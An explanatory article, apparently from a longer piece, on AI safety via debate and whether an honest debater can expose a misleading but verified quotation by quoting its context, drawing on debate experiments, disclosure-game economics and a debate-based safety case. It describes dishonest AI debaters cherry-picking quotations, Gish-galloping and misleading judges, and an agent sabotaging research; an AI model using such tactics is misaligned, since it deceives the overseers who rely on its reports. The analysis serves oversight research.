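# Can an honest debater always expose a misleading quotation by supplying its context?

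## What is the argument that context defeats a misleading quotation?

In AI safety research, debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue for answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems that know more than the people supervising them. Ordinary training rewards good answers, which stops working once the trainer can no longer tell them from bad answers that sound good. Proponents of debate hope that a person who could not check an answer alone can check it after a well-informed opponent has attacked it.

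Often the evidence is in documents too long for the judge to read, so the debaters read them and quote from them. A debater can then mislead the judge by quoting a passage accurately in support of a conclusion that the source as a whole does not support. The standard reply is that the opponent will quote the surrounding text. This is plausible, but it depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss.

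### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge needs some instruction for step four, such as this one from Irving and colleagues: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

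During training, a system debates a copy of itself, much as Go programs play against themselves. After training, the game can stop at step two, where the system gives its answer, without a debate. So the debates matter mainly for the habits they reinforce.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument rather than every consideration for and against each place. This can be enough because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out.

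This scheme doesn't assign either debater to the wrong answer, but experimenters usually do, because they want to know whether honesty wins. In those experiments, the honest debater argues for the correct answer without misleading the judge, and the dishonest debater argues for the wrong one.

### Quoting a document the judge cannot read

Some questions involve more material than any judge could take in. Irving and colleagues mention a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, and the whole internet when the question is which article about cats is best. Their solution is to let the debaters reveal small parts of the material as they argue, on one condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie." For example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers it.

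The condition rules out forgery but not selective quotation. In the paper's experiment, a digit-recognition game, the debaters revealed single pixels of an image. They could not lie about the pixels, but a dishonest player "could choose them adversarially to fool the judge". A dishonest debater can choose sentences from a report in the same way.

Later researchers turned this idea into the hidden-text debate, in which both debaters can read a document and the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Fiction helps because a judge can hardly know the answer beforehand. A debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 of quotation. The platform highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. If both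 debaters quoted to the limit, a round revealed about 1.8% of an average story.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and automated the check. Their software marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story and as unverified otherwise. They told judges to trust only verified quotations, but the AI judges did not always do so. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words per round, so the transcript of a three-round debate had at most 900 words.

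A verified quotation is an excerpt that software has matched to the document, so its wording cannot be false. The quotation budget is the limit on how much of the document, or how much text in all, a debater may show. One of the two set-ups caps quotation separately, while the other caps the whole argument and lets the debater divide the words between evidence and explanation.

Without verification the game would mostly fail. As Khan and colleagues observe, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right, and a judge with no access to the real story could not tell. The game also needs a budget because, as Michael and colleagues explain, debaters who could continue indefinitely might end up revealing the entire story, and the judge would no longer depend on them. To keep the exchange short, they also deducted a few points from the judge's score for every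 extra round. A budget represents the limited time of a real supervisor. It also makes it possible for a misleading excerpt to work, since an excerpt fools hardly anyone who has just read the whole document.

Misleading quotations are plainly dangerous when there is no opponent to answer them. Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. When Khan and colleagues read through the consultancies that had gone wrong, they found that advisers often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence and often did not get it. They then had no good way to tell an honest adviser, who had no such evidence to show, from a dishonest one who was withholding it. A judge could therefore verify every quotation and still choose the wrong answer.

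### From refuting lies to supplying context

The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters will be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They write that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, and they do not present it as a theorem about human judges. The claim also only compares the difficulty of the two jobs, so the debater with the easier one can still lose a given debate.

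A verified quotation is not a lie, even if the debater wants the judge to draw a false conclusion from it, so the central claim has to be extended to cover it. Most of that extension comes from the instructions that Irving and colleagues suggest for judges. The judge should punish misleading behaviour once the other player has revealed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. The argument about quotations then becomes a special case of the central claim, because leaving out context is a way of deceiving and restoring it is a way of refuting, which should be easier.

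In an invented example, a hospital tests a treatment on two groups of equal size, and its long report contains this sentence: "The treatment reduced deaths in the first week, but by the third week as many treated as untreated patients had died." The question for debate is whether the treatment lowered the number of deaths over the three weeks, and the correct answer is no.

The dishonest debater argues that the answer is yes and quotes "The treatment reduced deaths in the first week". The software finds a match and marks the quotation as verified. The quotation is cherry-picked, meaning that it is accurate but supports the claim only when read apart from the rest of the document. A judge who decided at this point would probably say yes.

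The honest debater now quotes the rest of the sentence. This is a cancelling passage, meaning another excerpt from the same document that removes the false impression and is short enough to show the judge. The dishonest debater cannot call it a fabrication, because the software has verified it too. The whole sentence is 117 characters long, less than half of what Michael and colleagues let a debater quote in one turn. Their interface also listed all quotations in the order they appeared in the story, so a judge using it would see the two halves one after the other.

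Under the rules that Irving and colleagues prefer, a debater loses the whole debate if the opponent shows that any one of their arguments is false or misleading, however good the others are. This lets a short debate settle a question with many branches, since the honest debater need not answer every point. Human judges may find the rule unnatural, and Irving and colleagues expect them to feel some temptation to keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point after a weaker one has turned out to be misleading. Michael and colleagues chose not to impose a maximal penalty for exposed lies, partly because honest debaters make mistakes too, but their judges usually penalized a debater heavily for an obvious lie anyway.

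The larger benefit comes in training, where a debater that keeps losing because of clipped quotations should learn to stop clipping them. If the argument works, opponents would eventually need cancelling passages only rarely, because debaters would expect them and quote fairly from the start.

### Four premises

Irving and colleagues describe a two-move debate with a formula that makes the assumptions easier to see. Call the question *q*, the first debater's statement *x* and the reply *y*. The judge is a function *H* that returns 1 if the first debater wins and 0 if the second does. The first debater can force a win when

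∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

or in words, when there is some statement that no reply can beat. Now let *x* and *y* be arguments built on quotations, and let the dishonest debater go first. Context defeats every misleading quotation only if the formula is false, so that for each *x* the dishonest debater might choose there is some *y* that makes the judge return 0.

That *y* has to come from somewhere in the document, and it has to be short enough for the rules to allow it. *H* has to respond to it correctly. And the formula only asks whether a winning reply exists, without asking whether anyone can find it; the theoretical results in the paper assume debaters with unlimited computing power. So the argument needs four premises:

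1. A cancelling passage exists.
2. The honest debater can find it.
3. It fits the quotation budget.
4. The judge gives it proper weight.

The treatment example satisfies all four because its author made it up to do so. A small change would make it fail. Suppose the report has no sentence about the third week and gives the daily deaths for sixty wards in sixty separate tables. The correct answer is still in the report, but only as spread context, which is correcting information distributed over a document so that no short excerpt contains enough of it.

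Suppose a debater quotes a damaging statement about a treatment, and the text that corrects it is in an appendix of a four-thousand-page filing, where the treatment goes by a code name. The honest debater can settle the matter with that text, but only if they find it. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. Self-play meets this condition by using the same system on both sides, but it does not make the two debaters' tasks equally hard. Finding the damaging statement may take less searching than finding the correction.

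A correction can also be available but too long. For example, the hospital may have moved patients between the groups, so that readers can't interpret the third-week figure without a page explaining who counted as treated.

Even after reading the full sentence, a judge who already believes in the treatment may dismiss the second half as a quibble. Irving and colleagues discuss this as belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than its logic, and they regard it as an open question whether people judge well enough for debate to work. The remedies they suggest include majority votes among several judges and better instructions.

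If one of the premises fails, the honest debater may still win. They may have other evidence for the right answer, or they may be able to describe the document in their own words and challenge the opponent to disagree. But the simple reply that "the other side will quote the rest" no longer works.

### What depends on it

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much could one day rest on the argument. A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence for each step, why a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and the danger they want to exclude is that it sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results. Debate is the training method. Their case has four claims:

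1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the debate game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Honesty here means giving correct answers. The claim that skill implies honesty is that the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases once training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.

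If cherry-picked quotations regularly won, because opponents could not cancel their effect or judges ignored the correction, training would reward using them. The agent would become very good at the game, as the first claim requires, but partly by misleading people, so we could not infer its honesty from its skill. Online training during deployment, which Buhl and colleagues rely on to keep the error rate from drifting, would continue to reward misleading quotations.

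Buhl and colleagues support that step by comparing debate with an imaginary procedure that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule on every line of dispute. The procedure would take far too much computation to run, but debate has to reach nearly the same answers as it would, and those answers have to be mostly true. Misleading quotations threaten both requirements. The procedure would find a cancelling passage that a real debater missed, so missing it can make debate's answers differ from the procedure's. A judge who reads the passage but underrates it is a problem for the procedure too, because it relies on the same judgement at the end of every line of dispute. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training. They worry about systematic errors, which would include a preference for the vivid half of a sentence.

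They judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and experiments have so far tested only parts of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests only a narrower prerequisite, namely whether debate helps a weaker judge identify correct answers more accurately in domains where someone can check them.

Buhl and colleagues also concede that the kind of debate they propose can miss statements that are true but subtly misleading. If the debaters are asked whether a research paper contains untrue claims, a paper that misleads through selective reporting may pass. They suggest holding debates about the agent's individual actions while it writes the paper, which they think would reduce the risk somewhat. They expect that other methods may be needed to catch errors that look harmless individually but do harm together.

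## When does supplying context work?

Let *t* be the document, *S* the claim in dispute and *q* the quotation (in the earlier formula, *q* was the question). Imagine a judge who reasons correctly from whatever text they have seen. The quotation is cherry-picked when this judge would find *S* probable after reading *q* alone and improbable after reading all of *t*:

P(*S* | *q*) > ½ and P(*S* | *t*) < ½

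The reply works when some excerpt *c* fits within the quotation budget *B* and brings the probability back down:

there is a *c* in *t* with length(*c*) ≤ *B* and P(*S* | *q*, *c*) < ½

The second line doesn't follow from the first, because the context that corrects the quotation may only exist spread across several passages. If the dishonest debater can quote again after the reply, *q* has to stand for everything they will have quoted by the end.

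For the honest debater to win, *c* has to be stronger evidence against *S* than *q* is for it. Suppose the judge starts out undecided, and a sentence like *q* is three times as likely to appear in the document if *S* is true as if it is false. After reading *q*, the judge should put the odds of *S* at three to one, or 75%. If the honest debater then quotes a caveat that is twice as likely to appear if *S* is false, the odds fall to three to two, or 60%, and the dishonest debater still wins. A successful reply has to be more than three times as likely to appear if *S* is false.

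The hospital example easily meets this standard because the rest of the sentence contradicts the claim outright. A remark that the sample was small, or that one ward kept poor records, only weakens a claim, so the honest debater may need several such remarks to win.

The condition takes for granted that the honest debater finds the passage and that the real judge reasons as well as the imaginary one.

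### Parties who can hide evidence but not forge it

Economists have studied a closely related problem for forty years. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when that information is verifiable. They found that this is true only under some conditions.

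Sometimes competition isn't necessary. If sellers can prove how good their products are but may also keep quiet, and the buyer knows this, the seller with the best product will prove it. The buyer then knows that a silent seller doesn't have the best product, so the seller with the second-best has a reason to prove its quality too, and so on until only the seller with the worst has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling. It requires a buyer who knows what the seller could have shown and why the seller might not want to show it. Accordingly, Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need a second party.

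The judge of a hidden-text debate is not well informed in this sense, since they don't know what the document might contain. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for such decision makers, but they identified an exception that suits debate well. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In other settings, the decision maker needs both competing parties and a sophisticated scepticism about what they present.

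In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize Milgrom and Roberts's central condition as the requirement that, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known. When this holds, the only equilibrium is one in which all the facts come out. If the decision maker ended up with a false belief, the party who wants the facts known could have done better by showing them, so the parties were not in equilibrium. A zero-sum debate between two opponents on a yes-or-no question meets this condition because, whichever answer is right, one of them gains when the judge learns it.

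That party must also be able to show the facts, though, and a debater on a budget cannot show the whole document. Lipman and Seppi showed in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992) that all the information can still come out in equilibrium when the parties have only very limited means of proof. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they looked for rules of inference that lead a decision maker to the full truth even if the decision maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They found that such rules need "surprisingly little provability" when the decision maker knows that the speakers' preferences conflict, since someone will then have an incentive to correct any mistaken inference.

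One such rule is to believe a speaker until another speaker refutes the claim. It works because refuting a false claim usually takes less evidence than proving what is true. If a defendant claims to have spent Tuesday in London, a prosecutor can refute this with a receipt the defendant signed in Leeds that day, without proving what the defendant was doing there.

Irving and colleagues saw the same effect in an informal game with human debaters. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel during the whole debate. The judge can learn almost nothing about the animal from one pixel. But if a debater claims that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, an opponent who knows the colour is wrong can reveal a pixel there to prove it. An opponent who doesn't do so has in effect conceded the colour. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely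 difficult to lie" in this game once the players knew how to play, though they ran no formal test.

The key assumption in debates about documents is that whenever a claim is false, someone has evidence that refutes it and wants to show it. The zero-sum rule ensures that the opposing debater wants to show such evidence, but whether it exists depends on the document.

Refuting a claim is different from making it look unlikely. Genuine evidence can refute a false claim, as a receipt from Leeds refutes a claim to have spent the day in London, but it cannot refute a true one. Quotations are seldom so decisive. A cherry-picked quotation can make a true claim look refuted, and the honest debater must then answer the apparent refutation. A judge who believes every claim until it seems refuted is therefore less protected than one who can recognise a real refutation.

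### Where the guarantee fails

Supplying context works only if the debaters can't forge evidence. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on well-informed, opposed parties when they are effectively deterred from misreporting, but that in many real situations they aren't. In a hidden-text debate, verification stops debaters from forging quotations, but not from misdescribing the document in their own words.

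Debaters must also be able to show the evidence that hurts their rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer, and each company decides whether to let consumers find out if its own drug works well for them. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of consumers. If only one discloses, it sells to 20% and its silent rival to 40%. If both disclose, each sells to 34%. Each company sells more by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither discloses and consumers learn nothing, even though the companies compete and would both sell more if both disclosed.

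The problem disappears if each company can also publish the facts about the other's drug, because each would gladly do so. Debaters who share a document are in this position, since either can quote any part of it. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, only if each party could supply as much information alone as all of them could together. A quotation budget breaks this condition, because one debater can't make up for everything the other fails to quote. The debate may still go well, but the general guarantee no longer applies.

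A third assumption is that the parties know the evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that most earlier work gave all informed parties identical information. In their own model, a party may know nothing and cannot prove its ignorance. Unravelling then stops, because a silent party may be ignorant rather than hiding something. The decision maker has to average over both possibilities, and silence looks worse when the party is more likely to be informed.

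Both debaters have access to the document, but the opponent may not have noticed the passage that matters. Take again the judge who puts the claim at 75% after the misleading quotation. Suppose that a decisive cancelling passage exists if and only if the claim is false, and that when it exists the opponent finds it nine times in ten. If the opponent produces nothing, the judge should now put the claim at about 97%. If the opponent found such passages only half the time, the figure would be 86%. So a judge who rightly expects good replies becomes more confident in a misleading quotation when no reply comes. Better opponents miss the passage less often, but each miss misleads the judge more.

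Kartik and colleagues also study what happens when disclosing evidence costs something. If disclosure is free, each party discloses exactly as much as they would alone, and the decision maker gains whatever the second party adds. If it is costly, each party discloses less than they would alone. Someone with moderately good evidence expects the other party's disclosures to move the decision maker part of the way towards what that person believes, so disclosing is less worthwhile. The decision maker gains one party's evidence but loses some of the other's, and Kartik and colleagues show that the loss can exceed the gain, even when the parties want opposite things.

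Kartik and colleagues find the reverse when hiding evidence carries a penalty, in which case adding a party makes the others disclose more. The one-flaw rule probably also encourages disclosure, since a debater who leaves something out risks losing the whole debate. The comparison is loose because the parties in their model face a fixed penalty for concealment, while a debater is penalized only if the opponent exposes the omission.

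### Two facts out of five

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out what a listener can achieve with time to hear only a few of the relevant facts. In their model, there are five facts, each favouring either debater 1 or debater 2. All count equally, and the right answer is the one that at least three of them support. Both debaters know all five facts, and the listener knows none. Debaters can reveal only facts in their own favour and can't misreport them.

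Glazer and Rubinstein let the listener hear only two facts. If the listener could hear three, the problem would be trivial, because the listener could ask debater 1 for three favourable facts and rule for debater 1 only if debater 1 produced them.

Suppose first that the listener takes the facts at face value and that all 32 combinations are equally likely. Debater 1 reveals a favourable fact, which raises the listener's probability that debater 1 is right from 50% to 69%. Debater 2 replies with a fact that supports the other side. Three facts remain hidden, and the probability returns to exactly 50%, even if all three favour debater 2. The reply has cancelled the effect of the first argument but hasn't made its conclusion improbable, so the condition for success isn't met.

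The listener can do better by taking account of which facts the debaters chose to reveal. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule, announced in advance, that gives the wrong answer in the fewest of the 32 cases. In the best format debater 1 reveals one fact and debater 2 replies with one. Numbering the facts from 1 to 5, one of the best rules is this:

| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 wins only by replying with | Debater 1 therefore wins if they also have |
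|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1 and 4 |

With good play on both sides, this rule gives the right answer in 29 cases and the wrong one in three. In one of the three, only facts 1 and 2 favour debater 1, who ought to lose. Debater 1 opens with fact 1, and the only winning reply is fact 2, which debater 2 can't use, so debater 2 loses despite having the other three facts. The same thing happens when only facts 3 and 4 favour debater 1. In the third case, facts 1, 3 and 5 favour debater 1, who ought to win but loses, because debater 2 can answer fact 1 with fact 2, and fact 3 or 5 with fact 4.

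No rule in this format does better, because debater 1 has at most five possible openings under any rule. Each opening wins only if debater 1 has a particular set of facts, made up of the opening fact and every fact that would have beaten it. So there are at most five winning sets.

A winning set of one fact is hopeless, because it lets debater 1 win in five cases where they have only one or two facts. A winning set of two facts causes one mistake, the case in which debater 1 has those two and nothing else. The rule must also let debater 1 win in the ten cases where they have exactly three facts. A winning set of three facts covers one of these cases, and a winning set of two covers three of them. This gives the following totals:

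- With no sets of two, the five winning sets cover at most five of the ten cases, so the rule makes at least five mistakes.
- With one set of two, they cover at most seven. The three missed cases and the one undeserved win make four mistakes.
- With two sets of two, they cover at most nine. The one missed case and the two undeserved wins make three.
- With three or more sets of two, debater 1 already has at least three undeserved wins.

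So the listener must either let debater 1 win some cases on too little evidence or demand so much evidence that debater 1 loses some cases they deserve to win. Because both debaters are truthful, fully informed and play perfectly, and the listener follows the best possible rule, the remaining mistakes come entirely from the limit on what the listener can hear.

Other formats produce more mistakes. The minimum is five if the debaters speak simultaneously, and four if only debater 1 speaks and reveals two facts. To keep it to four, the listener has to require either two facts from the group 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. Accepting any two facts would produce ten mistakes.

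The advantage of debate over a single speaker is therefore one case in 32, and, as Glazer and Rubinstein themselves point out, it depends on a rule that nobody would think of using. If the five facts are about cities, a listener could easily follow a rule such as "answer a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city, and any other with another from outside the region". With two Far Eastern cities among the five, that rule leads to seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to produce two cities from the same group leads to only four. In this small model, at least, a listener using a simple rule makes fewer mistakes after hearing one truthful speaker than after hearing two.

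Another odd property of the best rules is that a reply's strength depends on the argument it answers. Under the rule in the table, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 defeats the other, so if debater 1 opens with one of them, debater 2 can't win by replying with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein think people already judge arguments this way. They told 38 students that an opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok, and asked which city with improving education would make the best reply. Half chose Manila, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels each got at most 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

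Their explanation is that listeners treat the choice of a distant example as an admission that the nearer one would not have helped. If judges of quotations think similarly, a cancelling passage from the next sentence should persuade them more than an equally informative one from two hundred pages later. That would help the honest debater in the hospital example but hurt one whose only good evidence is in an appendix.

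Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate in which the right side always wins, even though the listener sees at most one fact. Debater 1 names three facts as favourable without revealing any, and debater 2 wins by revealing that one of them isn't. If debater 1 has three favourable facts, naming them is safe, but with fewer, debater 1 must include an unfavourable one. This is again Lipman and Seppi's point that a little proof is enough when one side makes a claim that the other can refute. The debaters must be able to make claims as well as show evidence, which they can also do when debating documents.

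### Four or six pixels

The digit-recognition game that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 tests selective but truthful evidence, and is simple enough for software to play almost perfectly. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels of its strokes. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six.

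In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit, and the other, the liar, named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing real pixels to the judge, up to four or six in all, and the judge chose between the two named digits. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one.

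| How the judge got its pixels | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From a debate, liar not committed to a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From a debate, liar committed to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The bottom row is the headline result, but it overstates how much debate improves the judge's accuracy, because choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten. Irving and colleagues did make the honest player's task harder by playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counting the image as lost if any lie succeeded. The middle row is a fairer comparison because the judge chooses among ten digits, as it does with random pixels. The gain there is 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six, compared with 37 and 29.5 in the bottom row.

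The gap between the two debate rows shows how much it matters that the liar has to commit to a claim. In the formal condition, the claim *S* is fixed, and the honest debater needs a reply that makes that one claim improbable. If the liar can switch from 3 to 5 to 8 as the players reveal pixels, the honest player must use two or three pixels to block every claim the liar could switch to. The usual rules of debate help because both debaters state their answers before they argue.

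The honest player also won more often when it moved second, which gave it the last move. With six pixels and a committed liar, it won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, it won 68.4% of the time when moving second and 51.0% when moving first, which is barely better than showing the judge random pixels.

The judge in this experiment was unsophisticated in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. It was trained on random pixels, so it treated pixels that a liar had carefully selected as if they were random, and it drew no conclusions from what either player had left out. Debate still helped it, which fits Milgrom and Roberts's finding that strongly opposed interests can make up for a decision maker's naivety. The players were close to ideal. Before each move they simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and checked the results against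 the judge itself, so they could predict almost exactly which pixels would persuade it. No debater reading a long document can search it so thoroughly or predict a human judge so well.

Even so, the honest player lost 11.1% of the six-pixel games against a committed liar and 14.8% of the four-pixel ones. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has ink nearly everywhere that a 5 does, so almost any pixel from the 5 is also consistent with an 8. Irving and colleagues think these errors probably occurred because they let players reveal only pixels of the strokes. Otherwise, an honest player could have shown the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. Excerpts from a document have the same limitation, since a debater can't quote the absence of a sentence.

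## Does refuting a misleading quotation cost more than making one?

Refuting a misleading quotation often takes more work than making one, though the extra work need not decide the debate. The honest debater has to find the missing context and use space to present it, and the judge has to understand it. A correction can be easy in one of these ways and hard in another. For example, a one-line footnote on page 3,000 is hard to find but easy to read, while a page of statistical qualifications right next to the quotation is easy to find but long and hard to follow.

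### Brandolini's law

People who think refutation is harder often cite Brandolini's law, the claim that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted it on Twitter in January 2013 after reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watching Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on a talk show. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845, writing that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long and dry dissertations to show that it was incomplete.

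The newsletter article *Brandolini's Law* calls the law a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and the numbers offered for it are anecdotes. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, said he needed three days to check a video about COVID-19 that had taken 15 minutes to make, which is about a hundred times as long if he worked eight-hour days. *Disinformation From Within and Brandolini's Law* reports a reply of over 9,000 words to about 80% of a 2,300-word article, or roughly five words for each word answered. Yates's figure mostly reflects research time, while the other measures length. Yates and the writer of the reply had both chosen targets they thought were full of errors.

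The imbalance between making and refuting should be smaller for verified quotations than for bullshit in general. A bullshitter can make things up, but a debater has to find a real passage that happens to mislead. The opponent also knows from the quotation where to start looking. But Bastiat's complaint that half-truths take longer to refute than to state still applies, because the full passage is longer than the part quoted.

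### Five quotations and a budget of 1,000 characters

Suppose each debater has a limit of 1,000 characters, and a misleading quotation takes 100 characters to make and 300 to correct. If the dishonest debater uses five, correcting them all would take 1,500 characters, so the honest debater can correct only three. The dishonest debater has used half of their limit and could add five more.

Raising the character limit for both sides doesn't help the honest debater. If a correction is three times as long as a misleading quotation, the honest debater can correct at most about a third of the quotations an opponent can make, whatever the limit. With 2,000 characters each, for example, the dishonest debater can make twenty misleading quotations and the honest debater can correct six. In spoken debates, making more claims than an opponent has time to answer is called a Gish gallop, after the creationist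 Duane Gish.

The tactic works in competitive debating, where judges penalize a speaker who leaves points unanswered. It fails under the one-flaw rule that Irving and colleagues prefer, because the honest debater in the example then needs 300 characters instead of 1,500. If the five corrections have lengths *c*₁ to *c*₅ and the budget is *B*, the two ways of judging require

- *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄ + *c*₅ ≤ *B*, if every quotation needs an answer
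- min(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₅) ≤ *B*, under the one-flaw rule

The rule also helps when the honest debater may not find every correction. If they have a 50% chance of finding each of five corrections, independently of the others, they will find all five only 3% of the time but at least one 97% of the time. Under the rule, each extra misleading quotation makes the dishonest debater more likely to lose.

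When every step in an argument is necessary, the one-flaw rule is ordinary logic, since breaking one step leaves the conclusion unsupported. But if five quotations each support an answer separately, the other four still support it after one is refuted, so a judge who applies the rule is mainly penalizing the debater for misleading the judge.

This helps explain why judges may be tempted to keep believing the other four quotations, as Irving and colleagues expect. Suppose the judge starts undecided and treats each of the five quotations as independent evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Together, the quotations bring the odds to 243 to one. If a correction just removes one of them, the odds are still 81 to one, and the judge's confidence falls only from 99.6% to 98.8%. The judge should also become suspicious of the other four, because a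 debater with good evidence would have had little need for a misleading quotation. But it is hard to work out how suspicious to be, and Irving and colleagues think judges may need explicit instructions.

The rule's definition of a flaw must also cover selection. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could make several correct claims that were misleading in combination. The honest debater had to choose one claim to dispute, but none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could then dispute what the claims implied together. Debaters who quote from documents need a similar option, because a set of quotations can mislead even if each one is fair.

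### Accidents and weak evidence

An honest debater can misquote by accident and still lose under the one-flaw rule. If each quotation has a 5% chance of being misleading by mistake, using five quotations instead of one raises the risk of losing this way from 5% to 23%. The rule therefore encourages honest debaters to check their quotations carefully and to use fewer of them. A dishonest debater with a weak case may spend the whole debate looking for such a mistake.

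Letting debaters take back their mistakes isn't a simple remedy. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. If Alice recommends Alaska, hears Bob recommend Bali and changes her answer to Hawaii, Bob should win. They concede that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, but they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters should already be using their best arguments. If debaters could withdraw quotations without penalty, a dishonest one could offer ten, withdraw the three that the opponent exposed and keep the other seven. A compromise would be to allow withdrawals without penalty only before the opponent has objected, and to have the judge consider whether an exposed mistake affected the answer. The judge would also need a rule for when both debaters have made mistakes.

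The rule can undervalue evidence that is weak by itself but strong in combination. Suppose an honest debater has five independent passages, each twice as likely to appear if their answer is right than if it is wrong. Together, the passages raise even odds to 32 to one, a probability of about 97%. The opponent can truthfully object that each passage proves very little, and a judge who counts this as a flaw will reject a strong case.

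Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They say this needs experiments, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. The proposal also needs a different way of scoring. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim is 98% likely to be true, but a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Their solution is a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. If each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, then compared with reporting 98%, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points 98% of the time and loses 5.3 points the other 2%, for an average loss of about 0.09.

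Weak evidence can even take fairly little work to check, provided the debater claims much more of it than the argument needs. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because two thirds of the published papers support it, and everyone agrees that a majority would be enough. If at most half of the papers actually support it, Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed as supporting her. If Bob checks one of the listed papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim, and after ten independent picks the chance rises to about 94%.

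If Alice instead claims 50 papers out of 99, one error overturns the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob win by pointing out that a single error would overturn the argument. The same arithmetic would apply to passages from a report.

### Describing the context before quoting it

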